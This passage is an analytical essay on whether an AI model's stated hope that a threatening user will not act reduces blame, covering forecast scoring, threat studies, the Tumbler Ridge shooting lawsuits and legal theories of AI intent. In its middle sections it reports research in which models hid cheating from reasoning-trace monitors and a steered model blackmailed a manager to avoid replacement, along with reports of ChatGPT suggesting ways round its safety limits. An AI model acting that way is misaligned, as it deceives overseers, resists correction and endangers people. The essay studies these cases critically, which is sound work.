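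The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. When 10% of users act, someone who forecasts 18% for every user gets the same score, 0.0964, as someone who forecasts 2%, though the first is too suspicious and the second too hopeful. To detect a hopeful bias, we have to compare the average forecast with the share of users who acted.

The Brier score does reward a forecaster who can tell dangerous users from harmless ones. Such a forecaster might say 40% for 20 of the users, of whom eight act, and 2.5% for the other 80, of whom two act. This forecaster is as well calibrated as the one who always says 10%, but gets a better score, 0.0675, and gives the higher estimate to eight of the ten users who act.

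Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which users acted. It also requires deciding beforehand what counts as acting and by when, since a 20% chance of an assault this week is a different claim from a 20% chance of one within ten years. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. If an assistant withholds addresses from the users it rates most likely to attack and few of them attack anyone, its estimates may have been too high, or its refusals may have prevented attacks.

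### What convicted threateners went on to do

Criminologists know the outcomes for one group of people who stated violent intentions. In *Threats to kill*, Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) traced 613 of the 668 people whom courts in the Australian state of Victoria had convicted of threatening to kill someone in 1993 and 1994. Ten years later, they searched a police database for new convictions. About 44% had since been convicted of violence. Nineteen people, or 3%, had committed a homicide, more than a hundred times the rate expected by chance.

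Those figures include violence against anyone. In 85 cases, about 14%, the offender had offended against the original victim again, sometimes only by stalking them or making another threat. About 10% had attacked the person they first threatened, and five of those victims died. For most of the 613, the threat had been a minor part of more serious offending. Among the 207 who had mainly or only made a threat and had not gone to prison for it, about 33% were later convicted of violence and 2.4% had killed someone.

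The man who says that his former partner "will pay" differs from the convicted group in several ways. Some of these differences would raise the estimate for him and others would lower it, so these percentages may not be a good starting point.

The Victorian offence required that the threat frighten the victim. She then had to report it, which surveys suggest about 30% of people who receive frightening threats do, and the police and courts had to act. Each step probably removed some of the less serious threats. An angry remark typed to a chatbot has gone through none of these steps, and the man who typed it may only be venting. But a man who asks for a woman's address and says nothing to her may be preparing to go there, whereas one who threatens her to her face may want to scare her. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier research, threats to public figures were of little use in predicting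 violence, or even indicated that it was less likely. What a threat predicts seems to depend on whom it concerns and how the person makes it.

The study also covers any violence over ten years, while the assistant needs to estimate the chance that the man will use this address to hurt this woman. Convictions miss a good deal of violence, so the true rates in the group were higher than the recorded ones. Everyone in the group had also been through a criminal court, which may have deterred some from offending again and made others more likely to.

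A more detailed profile of the user would help less than one might expect. The researchers built a statistical model from mental disorder, substance abuse, age at first conviction, and the absence of earlier convictions. (In this group, a clean record was associated with more later violence.) The model identified 67% of those who became violent and wrongly picked out 29% of those who did not. About 64% of the people it picked out were later violent, though the researchers warn that this may overstate the model's accuracy because they tested it on the same people they used to build it.

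That 64% depends on how common violence was in the group. If the same model were equally accurate for 10,000 chatbot users, of whom 100 would attack someone, it would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 2,871 others, so only about 2% of the flagged users would be dangerous. An assistant usually has less information than the researchers did, because it sees a few messages and no police or hospital records.

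### What language models' probabilities are like

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) cites 2024 research in which some systems built on language models forecast public events nearly as well as crowds on prediction markets. That accuracy may not extend to predicting whether one particular man will go to his former partner's house. Many people write about elections and prices beforehand, and the results are published, but hardly anyone has written about what this man will do.

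Cho and Koshiyama tested whether models lean towards good outcomes when estimating probabilities. They gave 16 models from eight developers 60 short scenarios in fields such as study, business and health. They asked each model for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. The two answers should add to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call any excess over 100 the model's skew and interpret a positive skew as optimism. Fourteen models had positive skews of 4 to 17 points, and the exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

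Skew is a doubtful measure of optimism. A model that gives a student a 70% chance of passing an exam and a 40% chance of failing has a skew of +10. A model that gives a 40% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing has the same skew, even though it rates failure as more likely. A model that gives every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing has a skew of zero, because its answers are consistent, however optimistic they are. Cho and Koshiyama also define separate scores for the good and bad outcomes, which can distinguish some of these patterns, but the skew adds the two together. The ranking does show that the models' answers depended on whether they were asked about the good outcome or the bad one.

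This matters for an assistant that hopes a user will not act. With a skew of 10, it might say that the man is 85% likely to leave his former partner alone, which implies a 15% risk, but also that he is 25% likely to hurt her. The assistant could therefore lower its estimate by asking itself only the more comfortable question, whether he will leave her alone, without making up any reason to trust him. A careful assistant would ask both questions and would not simply keep the lower figure.

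Other results in the study suggest that such estimates respond poorly to evidence. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models sets of scenarios in which the evidence grew steadily stronger in one direction, so the probability should have moved steadily too. The models' estimates failed to do this in 27% to 47% of cases. An assistant with this weakness might not raise its estimate even after the man's second message was plainly worse than his first.

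When a scenario stated how often the outcome occurred, such as a programme accepting 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure and its answers became consistent. But nobody can give an assistant a comparable rate for men who write that a former partner "will pay".

Cho and Koshiyama also compared raw models with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. The further training lowered the skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. Reliable estimates from one model are therefore weak evidence that another model's estimates are reliable.

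The study does not test calibration or follow-through by users. Its scenarios are invented, so no later outcome can show whether an estimate was right. Yong and Bach's experiments on excuses are closer to the running case, but their prompts did not come from real users either. We therefore cannot learn from either study how many users would have acted when a model estimated a 20% chance that they would.

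### Why hopeful errors go uncorrected

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 2% chance learns the next day whether it rained, but an assistant that estimates the chance that a user will attack his former partner may never learn whether he did. The user has no reason to come back and report it. The police may never learn about the conversation, and if they do, they have no reason to tell the assistant what happened. A single result would rarely change the model anyway, since developers normally train models in large batches rather than after each conversation.

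The developer may hear about the worst cases from journalists or lawyers, but these reports can make an assistant's estimates look too high when they are far too low. Suppose an assistant estimates that each of 1,000 users has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack, when the true rate is 10%. That estimate predicts 20 attacks, but 100 occur. If the developer hears about only one attack in 50, it will know of two, far fewer than the 20 predicted.

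Complaints are also skewed toward needless refusals. A man who wanted to return his former partner's belongings by post can object as soon as the assistant refuses to help, but a woman whose attacker got her address from an assistant may not know that it was involved. If a developer trains its model on users' ratings, needless refusals are likely to lower those ratings, while a dangerous answer may well please the user who asked for it. Training could therefore gradually lower the model's estimates of how often users will act on harmful requests, without anyone intending it.

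In principle, a developer could copy the Australian method and match a sample of conversations with later police records. Warren and colleagues permanently de-identified their data after linking the records. They did not ask for consent, which they thought would be hard to get and would leave them with a small, unrepresentative sample. The privacy objection is stronger for chatbot users, most of whom have no criminal conviction and many of whom have never given the developer a verified name.

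The assistant's 20% estimate counts against it even if the estimate is unreliable, because doubt about a probability doesn't make it smaller. If the assistant thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, it should still act as though the chance were 20%. The doubt is a good reason to ask the man what he means before answering.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In one case, a company reviewed a user's conversations, judged how dangerous she was, and later learned what she did. On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

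Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged posts in which she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and about a dozen employees read them, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). OpenAI banned her account but did not tell the police. The company has admitted that she got around the ban with a second account, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

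#### Why OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police

OpenAI could ban her for breaking its terms of service, but it reported users to the police only if its reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* explains. The company concluded that her posts did not meet that standard.

Accounts of what the reviewers thought differ. According to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs claim that two employees believed the shooter was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The mother of a girl who survived with severe injuries has said that 12 employees wanted to contact them. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites the *Wall Street Journal*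 for the more cautious claim that some reviewers wanted to contact the authorities and the company's leaders decided against it.

The dispute is about timing as well as probability, because the threshold required harm to be "imminent". She attacked eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who thought in June that she was not about to hurt anyone could have been right. A reviewer could also have thought she was quite likely to kill people within a year and still found that she fell short of the threshold, in which case the fault would lie in the rule rather than the estimate.

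After the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, that it had made its criteria for alerting the police more flexible. OpenAI now allows that a user may be dangerous even if she has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and under the new rules the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked exactly when these changes took effect, but OpenAI did not say. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

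#### Whose estimate it was

OpenAI, not ChatGPT, decided not to call the police. An automated system picked out the posts, employees read them, and the company applied its rule. This does not show whether the model that had been talking to her estimated what she would do. The employees were also deciding whether to report her, whereas the assistant in the running case is deciding whether to answer. A needless report may bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a story, while a refusal to look up an address does an honest user much less harm. It can therefore be reasonable to require stronger evidence before calling the police than before refusing to help.

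According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that when Van Rootselaar wanted details of violent scenarios, ChatGPT suggested ways for her to evade its safety limits. If so, we could criticise those answers even if the employees' estimate in June was sound.

#### What the shooting says about the estimate

Anyone who judged her not dangerous enough was not necessarily careless, because a good estimate can precede a terrible outcome. If reviewers correctly gave each of 1,000 flagged users a 0.1% chance of killing someone, we should expect about one of them to kill. Journalists would then investigate that one case and hear nothing of the other 999. An attack is some evidence that the estimate was too low, since attacks are more likely when the risk is high, but the evidence is weak if we chose the case because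 there was an attack.

The posts the reviewers read are better evidence. If several trained people saw the same posts and thought the threat credible, the company's leaders needed a good reason to disagree. OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today shows that it now prefers a different rule, but the old rule may have been reasonable to defend at the time.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, stresses that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and that with so many users and so much violent talk online, false alarms would be common. She nonetheless favours a narrow legal duty for AI companies to protect people or warn of danger, and regards the OpenAI case as fairly straightforward because the system had flagged the posts and people had reviewed them. A broad duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that would oblige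 them to act, though she expects courts would reject such wilful blindness. A company that stopped monitoring would also lose its best chance of discovering that its estimates were too hopeful.

#### The lawsuits

Families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. In September, people who had been at the school filed thirty more suits, seeking punitive damages for what they call OpenAI's "reckless disregard for public safety" (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Later that month the government of British Columbia also sued OpenAI, alleging negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The aiding claim looks difficult after *Taamneh*, because not calling the police is very different from consciously taking part in a murder. The accusation of recklessness depends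 more directly on what the reviewers believed.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the case that gives Lior's article its title. In that case, a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports.

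The company also pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The lack of a named target is relevant under *Tarasoff*, where the therapist knew who was in danger. It is weaker evidence of how likely she was to attack someone, as OpenAI itself accepted when it stopped expecting dangerous users to name a target. The fall in messages is also weak evidence, since a person may write less because she has lost interest or because she has finished planning.

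By early December 2026 the court had not decided whether the suits could go ahead, and OpenAI's separate request to move them to British Columbia was due to be heard on 17 December. CityNews reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, including the removal of tactical advice on making weapons. Readers will be able to compare the messages from before the ban with OpenAI's decision in June 2025, but they will know what happened afterward, which the reviewers did not.

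## Whether a language model can hope, and who answers for it

In the running case, we assume that the assistant hopes the man will calm down. With a real assistant, an investigator would start from a sentence in a reasoning trace, such as "He sounds angry, and I hope he doesn't do anything to her." A court or a critic would then have to decide what that sentence proves about the model and whether it affects anyone's blame.

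### Three senses of machine hope

The weakest claim is that the model wrote hopeful words. Anyone can check this by reading the transcript, but the words are very little evidence that the model hopes, since a printed get-well card also contains hopeful words. Language models learn from human writing, and people who describe a danger often add that they hope it will pass, so a model may have learned to do the same.

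A stronger claim is that the model has an internal state that works like a hope. Such a state would represent the harm as possible and as something to avoid, and would make the model more likely to act in ways that prevent it. Researchers could look for it by sending the assistant the man's request in a hundred wordings. If the assistant often asked why he wanted the address, or steered him towards a solicitor, something in it would be working to prevent the harm. A better test is to strengthen or weaken the suspected state and see whether the answers change.

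The strongest claim is that the model feels hope, and there is no agreed test for this. A model's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to describe feelings from people who have them, and its developer may have trained it to describe itself in a particular way. Experiments on behaviour and internal states can support the claim that the model has a state that functions like hope, without showing that it feels anything.

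An argument that hope reduces the assistant's blame needs the claim that something in the model functions as hope. Hopeful words connected to nothing else in the model don't show what it was aiming at. If the words express a state that affects its behaviour, that state could rule out purpose and help answer a charge of indifference, as hope does for the clerk at the enquiry desk. Feeling the hope would add little, since the clerk's hope is heartfelt and she is still reckless.

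Some people think that only a being with feelings can deserve blame. If they are right and the assistant feels nothing, it can't deserve blame, so there is none for its hope to reduce.

A defender who relies on a working hope also has to explain why the assistant gave the man the address without asking a single question first. The more strongly that hope steers the assistant away from harm, the harder this is to explain.

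### Whether a reasoning trace shows what drives the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

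The result shows that a trace can leave out something that changed the answer, although both models are now old and a hint in an exam question is very different from a threat against a former partner. An assistant might likewise give out an address because its training rewarded quick, complete answers, while its trace records only concern for the woman.

Reasoning traces seem more reliable when a model can't do the task without them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only rationalises it, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model working through a long calculation has to write down the intermediate steps, so a reader can see much of what it is doing. Handing over an address requires no such steps, so the answer might well be the same without the sentence about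 hope.

Developers can also change what a trace contains without changing what the model does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its trace that it was going to cheat. When they penalised it for writing this, it often went on cheating but stopped saying so in its trace. A developer that rewarded kind-sounding traces could presumably produce an assistant that writes "I hope she'll be safe" but gives out just as many addresses.

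These findings weaken the written hope as evidence that the assistant cared, but much less as evidence that it was aware of the danger. To write "I hope he doesn't do anything to her" about this man, the model must have picked up the possibility of violence from his message. A language model also produces each new word from the text so far, including its own trace, so it wrote the answer from text that indicated the danger. This doesn't prove awareness in the sense that applies to a person, but if we are willing to speak of an assistant's awareness at all, a specific written hope is fairly good evidence of it.

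The model's hope is evidence only if it is specific to the threat. Investigators can test this by replacing "she will pay" with "it's her birthday" in the man's message. If the model still writes that it hopes nobody gets hurt, the sentence is a habit and doesn't show how the model understood him. If the model writes it only when the message contains a threat, the sentence probably reflects what the model detected.

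A trace that doesn't mention a danger isn't proof that the model missed it, since traces often omit things that influence a model's output. If it were treated as proof, an assistant whose developer trained it to write short, cheerful traces could look innocent next to one whose traces express worry.

### Emotion-like states inside models

Research on models' internal activity bears more directly on the claim about function. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in fitting situations. When a user described taking increasingly large doses of a painkiller, for example, the fear pattern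 grew stronger and the calm pattern weaker.

The researchers also strengthened some of the patterns artificially. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that had learned a compromising secret about the manager who was about to replace it. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail him, while strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. In programming tests, strengthening the desperation pattern led to more cheating, sometimes without any emotional language in the trace.

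The researchers call these states functional emotions and say that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. The experiments give some support to the idea that an assistant can hope, because they show that an emotion-like state can steer what a model does. They also show that such a state can operate when the text gives no sign of it. If that is true of desperation, a calm sentence about hope is poor evidence of the model's internal state.

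Emotion-related patterns inside language models don't establish that any model hopes a user will refrain from violence. The same patterns become active when a model writes about a fictional character's emotions, so when a man asks for his former partner's address, a pattern for hope might reflect his hopes or hers rather than the assistant's. Researchers would have to show that the pattern concerned her safety, and that strengthening it made the assistant more likely to withhold the address. They could follow Yong and Bach's experiment on perceived harm, in which raising that measure led to more refusals.

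An assistant's own report is not much use as evidence of whether it hoped. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time, though that is too often to be luck.

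### If the system intends nothing

Many lawyers would say that this research is irrelevant. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) take the view that an AI system has no intentions or other state of mind to find. They worry that rules requiring a state of mind could therefore leave nobody liable for some harmful output. A company may not know that its chatbot is producing a particular falsehood about someone, and a user who repeats the falsehood may believe it.

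As a remedy, they propose that defamation law drop the state-of-mind requirement when an AI system produces the statement. A company would be liable only if its system's design did not follow standard practices for reducing the risk of false statements.

If courts extended this approach to answers that help violent users, the assistant's hope would be irrelevant and its 20% estimate would not be proof of recklessness, because a system without a state of mind can't hope or consciously disregard a risk. Courts would ask whether the developer had taken the usual steps to stop its assistant from giving addresses to people who make threats.

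In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) apply objective standards more widely. An objective standard compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant thought. Ayres and Balkin suggest that when the law requires an intention, it should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also suggest asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably, in cases where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human being.

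A one-in-five chance of violence is foreseeable, so if the presumption is read literally, the assistant would be presumed to intend the attack, while a clerk with the same estimate would only be reckless. But the rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support, from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, requires substantial certainty, as did the court in *Matheson*. With that limit, the presumption would not apply at 20%. On either reading, a hope could not rebut the presumption, because the presumption doesn't depend on what the program wants.

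They argue against a subjective standard for AI programs because such standards exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online understood how threatening his words were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging the legal limit. A program has no freedom of its own to protect and can't be frightened into silence. Users do lose something if fear of liability makes developers train their assistants to refuse too much, but a court can consider that loss when it decides what a reasonable developer would do.

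Ayres and Balkin also hold that people should not owe a lighter duty of care because they use an AI program instead of a human. Otherwise, a company could replace the clerk at its enquiry desk with an AI assistant and avoid the question of what was noticed there about the man.

The assistant's estimate still matters somewhat, even under an objective standard. If the assistant regularly distinguishes threatening messages from harmless ones in its traces, a safeguard based on that distinction was technically possible. The developer could then hardly argue that no reasonable design would have caught the man's request.

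### If a system can have intentions

Ashton thinks intent doesn't require a human brain and can be defined precisely enough to test for in an algorithm. Under this approach, the assistant's hope is relevant only if it is part of the assistant's purpose.

A proposed exception to oblique intent, which is roughly the English counterpart of knowledge in the Model Penal Code, illustrates the difference. Ashton reports that J. C. Smith proposed it in 1990 for someone whose purpose is to avoid the very result he knows will follow. For example, a father might throw his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child, because the child would otherwise die in the fire. Under this exception, he does not intend the injury, because he throws the child to save it from harm.

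In another variant, the man writes that he is in the woman's street with a loaded gun. An assistant that gives him the house number, hoping that he will miss, can't use the father's excuse, because it doesn't give him the number to protect her. If it gave him the police station's address instead, its purpose would be to protect her. A purpose that guided the answer would help excuse the assistant, but its hope that he will miss had no effect on what it told him.

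Ashton warns that an algorithm might underestimate the likelihood of a harm to avoid intending it. A definition of intent that relied entirely on the algorithm's own prediction would reward this underestimate, as the own-estimate view of blame also does.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan takes a third position that draws on both sides. He says an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. But he still wants courts to ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

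His examples are persuasive. In one, a user who claims she wants to defend against chemical weapons tricks a model into explaining how to make one. The model may have checked her story as carefully as a reasonable person would, but the developer could still be at fault if it had no monitoring that would have detected signs of her real purpose.

In another example, a user tells one of a developer's models things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different model from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model never received the earlier messages, so it would be hard to call it careless. Ramakrishnan argues that what matters morally is whether the developer should have connected the two conversations, not which model she asked.

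The man in the running case could likewise make his threat to one model and get the address from another. The second model would then have nothing to hope about, but the woman would be in the same danger and the developer would face the same question.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and one that courts have always been willing to infer or impute. They therefore would not ask whether an AI system really has intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

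On this view, a court could treat an assistant's conduct as intentional for one purpose but not for another, and then attribute that conduct to the people behind the system. A hope that appeared only in the trace would resemble the farmer's unspoken joke, because the man saw only an address.

### Why the assistant's hope is not the developer's

If an assistant can't be blamed, people may worry that nobody can. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He was concerned that a manufacturer can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour it couldn't foresee or control.

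A British case illustrates such a gap. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise". He was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that a person who had written such replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on Replika's liability.

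An assistant's expressed hope that no one will be hurt doesn't show that its developer had good intentions. The developer's lawyers could cite the hope in the trace, but the developer's employees were not in the conversation, had never heard of the man or his former partner, and formed no wish about either of them. The hope was a feature of the product's output, like a "Drive safely" message on a car's display, which doesn't make the carmaker considerate.

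The developer also cannot rely on the assistant's hope and ignore the rest of the trace. If a court attributed the assistant's state of mind to the developer, it would have to include the 20% estimate, and the developer would then have been aware of a serious risk and gone ahead.

For the same reason, an assistant's awareness of one man's threat doesn't show that anyone at the company knew of it. Ashton thinks that proof of intent in an algorithm might be useful evidence of its owner's state of mind, but he doesn't equate the two. He also points out that a developer can't be an accessory to its own assistant, because an accessory normally has to assist a crime and what an algorithm does is not legally a crime. A prosecutor would have to find fault in what the developer itself did and knew.

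### When the developer knows about the pattern

Suppose a developer reviews a month of conversations and finds 500 in which the assistant noticed a threat, wrote that it hoped the user would not act, and gave him the address anyway. If the assistant's estimates of the chance of an attack averaged 20% and were roughly accurate, the developer should expect about 100 attacks (500 × 0.2). If the developer leaves the assistant unchanged, its own managers know about the danger and are choosing to continue.

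The hopeful sentences now count against the company, because each one marks a conversation in which the system detected a warning sign and its design still let the answer through. One remedy would be a filter that detects such sentences, withholds the address and offers a solicitor's letter instead. If an assistant gave 500 dangerous answers without any sign of noticing the danger, its developer would have a harder problem to solve and a somewhat better excuse.

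Whether the company is liable may depend on how specific its knowledge is. Henderson and colleagues explain that courts have often required knowledge of a particular falsehood or infringement, and that awareness of a general problem may not be enough. Every developer knows that some users are violent. A developer has much more specific knowledge if it knows that its assistant regularly gives addresses to people whose threats the assistant has recognised, even if nobody at the company can identify the next victim.

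The criminal cases that Just Security discusses support the same conclusion. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a woman in San Francisco kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. She had been told to muzzle and train them, and she knew she wasn't strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life. She didn't have to want the death or think it highly probable.

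Prosecutors have found it much harder to convict manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The state alleged that Ford's executives knew of the defect and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security concludes that the criminal risk for AI developers is currently low, but that it would rise for a developer that received repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and refused to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards.

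To convict a developer of aiding users' crimes, prosecutors would also have to prove that it meant to help. The managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers, so juries could infer that they meant to help. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies as it would any other parcel, and prosecutors dropped their case four days into the trial. A developer looks more like FedEx if it merely tolerates an assistant that complies while hoping the user will not act, but it would be closer to Backpage if it instructed the assistant to reassure worried users and then supply the address.

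Civil courts can act on less. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which Ramakrishnan describes, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he was likely to do so. Ramakrishnan would give AI developers a broadly similar duty, and thinks the case for it is strong because they make their agents rather than just hire them.

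Morally, the managers are in the same position as the assistant in the running case, but on a larger scale. They may sincerely hope that none of the 500 users will attack anyone. Their hope deserves no more credit than the assistant's, and their failure to act on it is harder to forgive because they know the risk, have weeks to think about it, and can change the assistant, whereas the assistant had only a few seconds and one man's message.

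### The temptation not to look

A developer that never reads its assistant's traces will never learn about the 500 conversations. Lior thought a broad duty to warn could tempt developers to avoid such knowledge, and Henderson and colleagues see the same temptation in rules based on recklessness. Attempts to correct the model can also be evidence that the developer knew of the problem.

An objective standard removes part of a developer's temptation to stay ignorant, because ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have checked how its assistant responds to threats. But the standard helps little if outsiders can't find out what the developer chose not to examine, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

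Training the assistant to stop writing about its worries would be a worse response. The traces would look clean, but the experiment on cheating suggests that the behaviour might continue unchanged. A developer that did this knowingly would destroy its best means of finding dangerous requests, and would deserve more blame than one that left the hopeful sentences in place but was slow to act on them.

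## How people assign blame when harm was foreseen but unwanted

Under the Model Penal Code, jurors decide whether conduct deserves condemnation as a gross deviation, so ordinary people's sense of blame affects verdicts. People may give an agent more or less credit for its hopes than the arguments so far support. Psychologists study these judgements by varying what an agent wants or foresees in short stories and asking people how much blame it deserves.

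### Wanting the harm and foreseeing it

In one story from *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), a sculpture student called Jenny is about to weld a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal. She thinks the heat will either burn her partner or do no harm. Her partner then either gets burned or happens to let go. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings. Volunteers on a website read one story from each setting. One group of 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, from 1 to 7, and another 160 rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was.

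Belief had the largest effect on ratings of both blame and wrongness. It accounted for 50% of the variation in average blame between versions of a story, compared with 22% for the outcome and 13% for desire. For wrongness, the shares were 62% for belief, 21% for desire and 3% for the outcome.

Desire matters more than 13% suggests, because a factor's share of the variation grows with the square of the difference it makes. Every combination of factors carried equal weight in the analysis, so we can recover the relative size of two effects from the square root of their shares:

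effect of desire ÷ effect of belief = √(13 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.51

Removing the agent's wish for the harm therefore lowered blame about half as much as removing the belief that harm would follow. The two factors hardly interacted, so removing the wish lowered blame by about the same amount whether or not the agent foresaw the harm. Given the shares, that reduction was at most about 1.4 points if the effects of belief, desire and outcome simply add up, because together they can't exceed the scale's six-point range.

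People blame someone who foresees a harm but does not want it, though less than they blame someone who also wants it. In Cushman's example, a host who serves a cake that she believes is poisoned does wrong even if she does not want to hurt her guest. He thinks she does nothing wrong if she hopes the cake is poisoned but does not believe at all that it is.

The reduction of up to 1.4 points doesn't show how much hope reduces blame, because the story says only that Jenny doesn't want to burn her partner. She might hope that her partner will be safe, or she might not care. An assistant that was indifferent to the woman's safety would presumably get about the same reduction in blame as one that hoped the man would calm down, since neither wanted her hurt. Jenny also believes that the heat will burn her partner, whereas the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance of violence. The experiment doesn't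 show how people assign blame when someone thinks harm is that unlikely.

Desire mattered much more when Cushman asked another group how much the agent should be punished. It accounted for 30% of the variation and belief for 38%, so by the same calculation desire made almost nine-tenths as much difference as belief. This fits the legal practice of convicting two people of the same offence but considering their attitudes at sentencing.

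### Anger and the word "intentional"

People who read about unintended harm respond to both what the agent was aware of and what he wanted. Laurent, Nuñez and Schweitzer (2016), in *Unintended, but still blameworthy*, varied awareness and desire separately in two experiments, with 149 and 141 participants. In both, awareness and desire each made participants angrier with the agent and more inclined to call him negligent. In the first experiment, which concerned the death of a pet, they raised negligence ratings by the same amount.

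That is odd, because wanting a pet dead doesn't make a man less observant. The analysis suggests that anger explains the result, since anger accounted for the effect of awareness and desire on perceived negligence, and also for participants' wish to punish. This kind of analysis can't prove that anger came first. But if the explanation is right, an assistant's stated hope might reduce blame by making people less angry with it, even though the hope doesn't change the risk.

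Participants in the first experiment also rated how intentional the killing was, on a six-point scale. The average was 2.0 when the man was aware but did not want the pet to die, 3.2 when he wanted it to die but was not aware, and 4.0 when both were true. Desire affected these ratings more than awareness did. Most people would probably say that a clerk who foresaw and dreaded the assault was blameworthy but did not intend it, which is close to what the Code's definitions imply.

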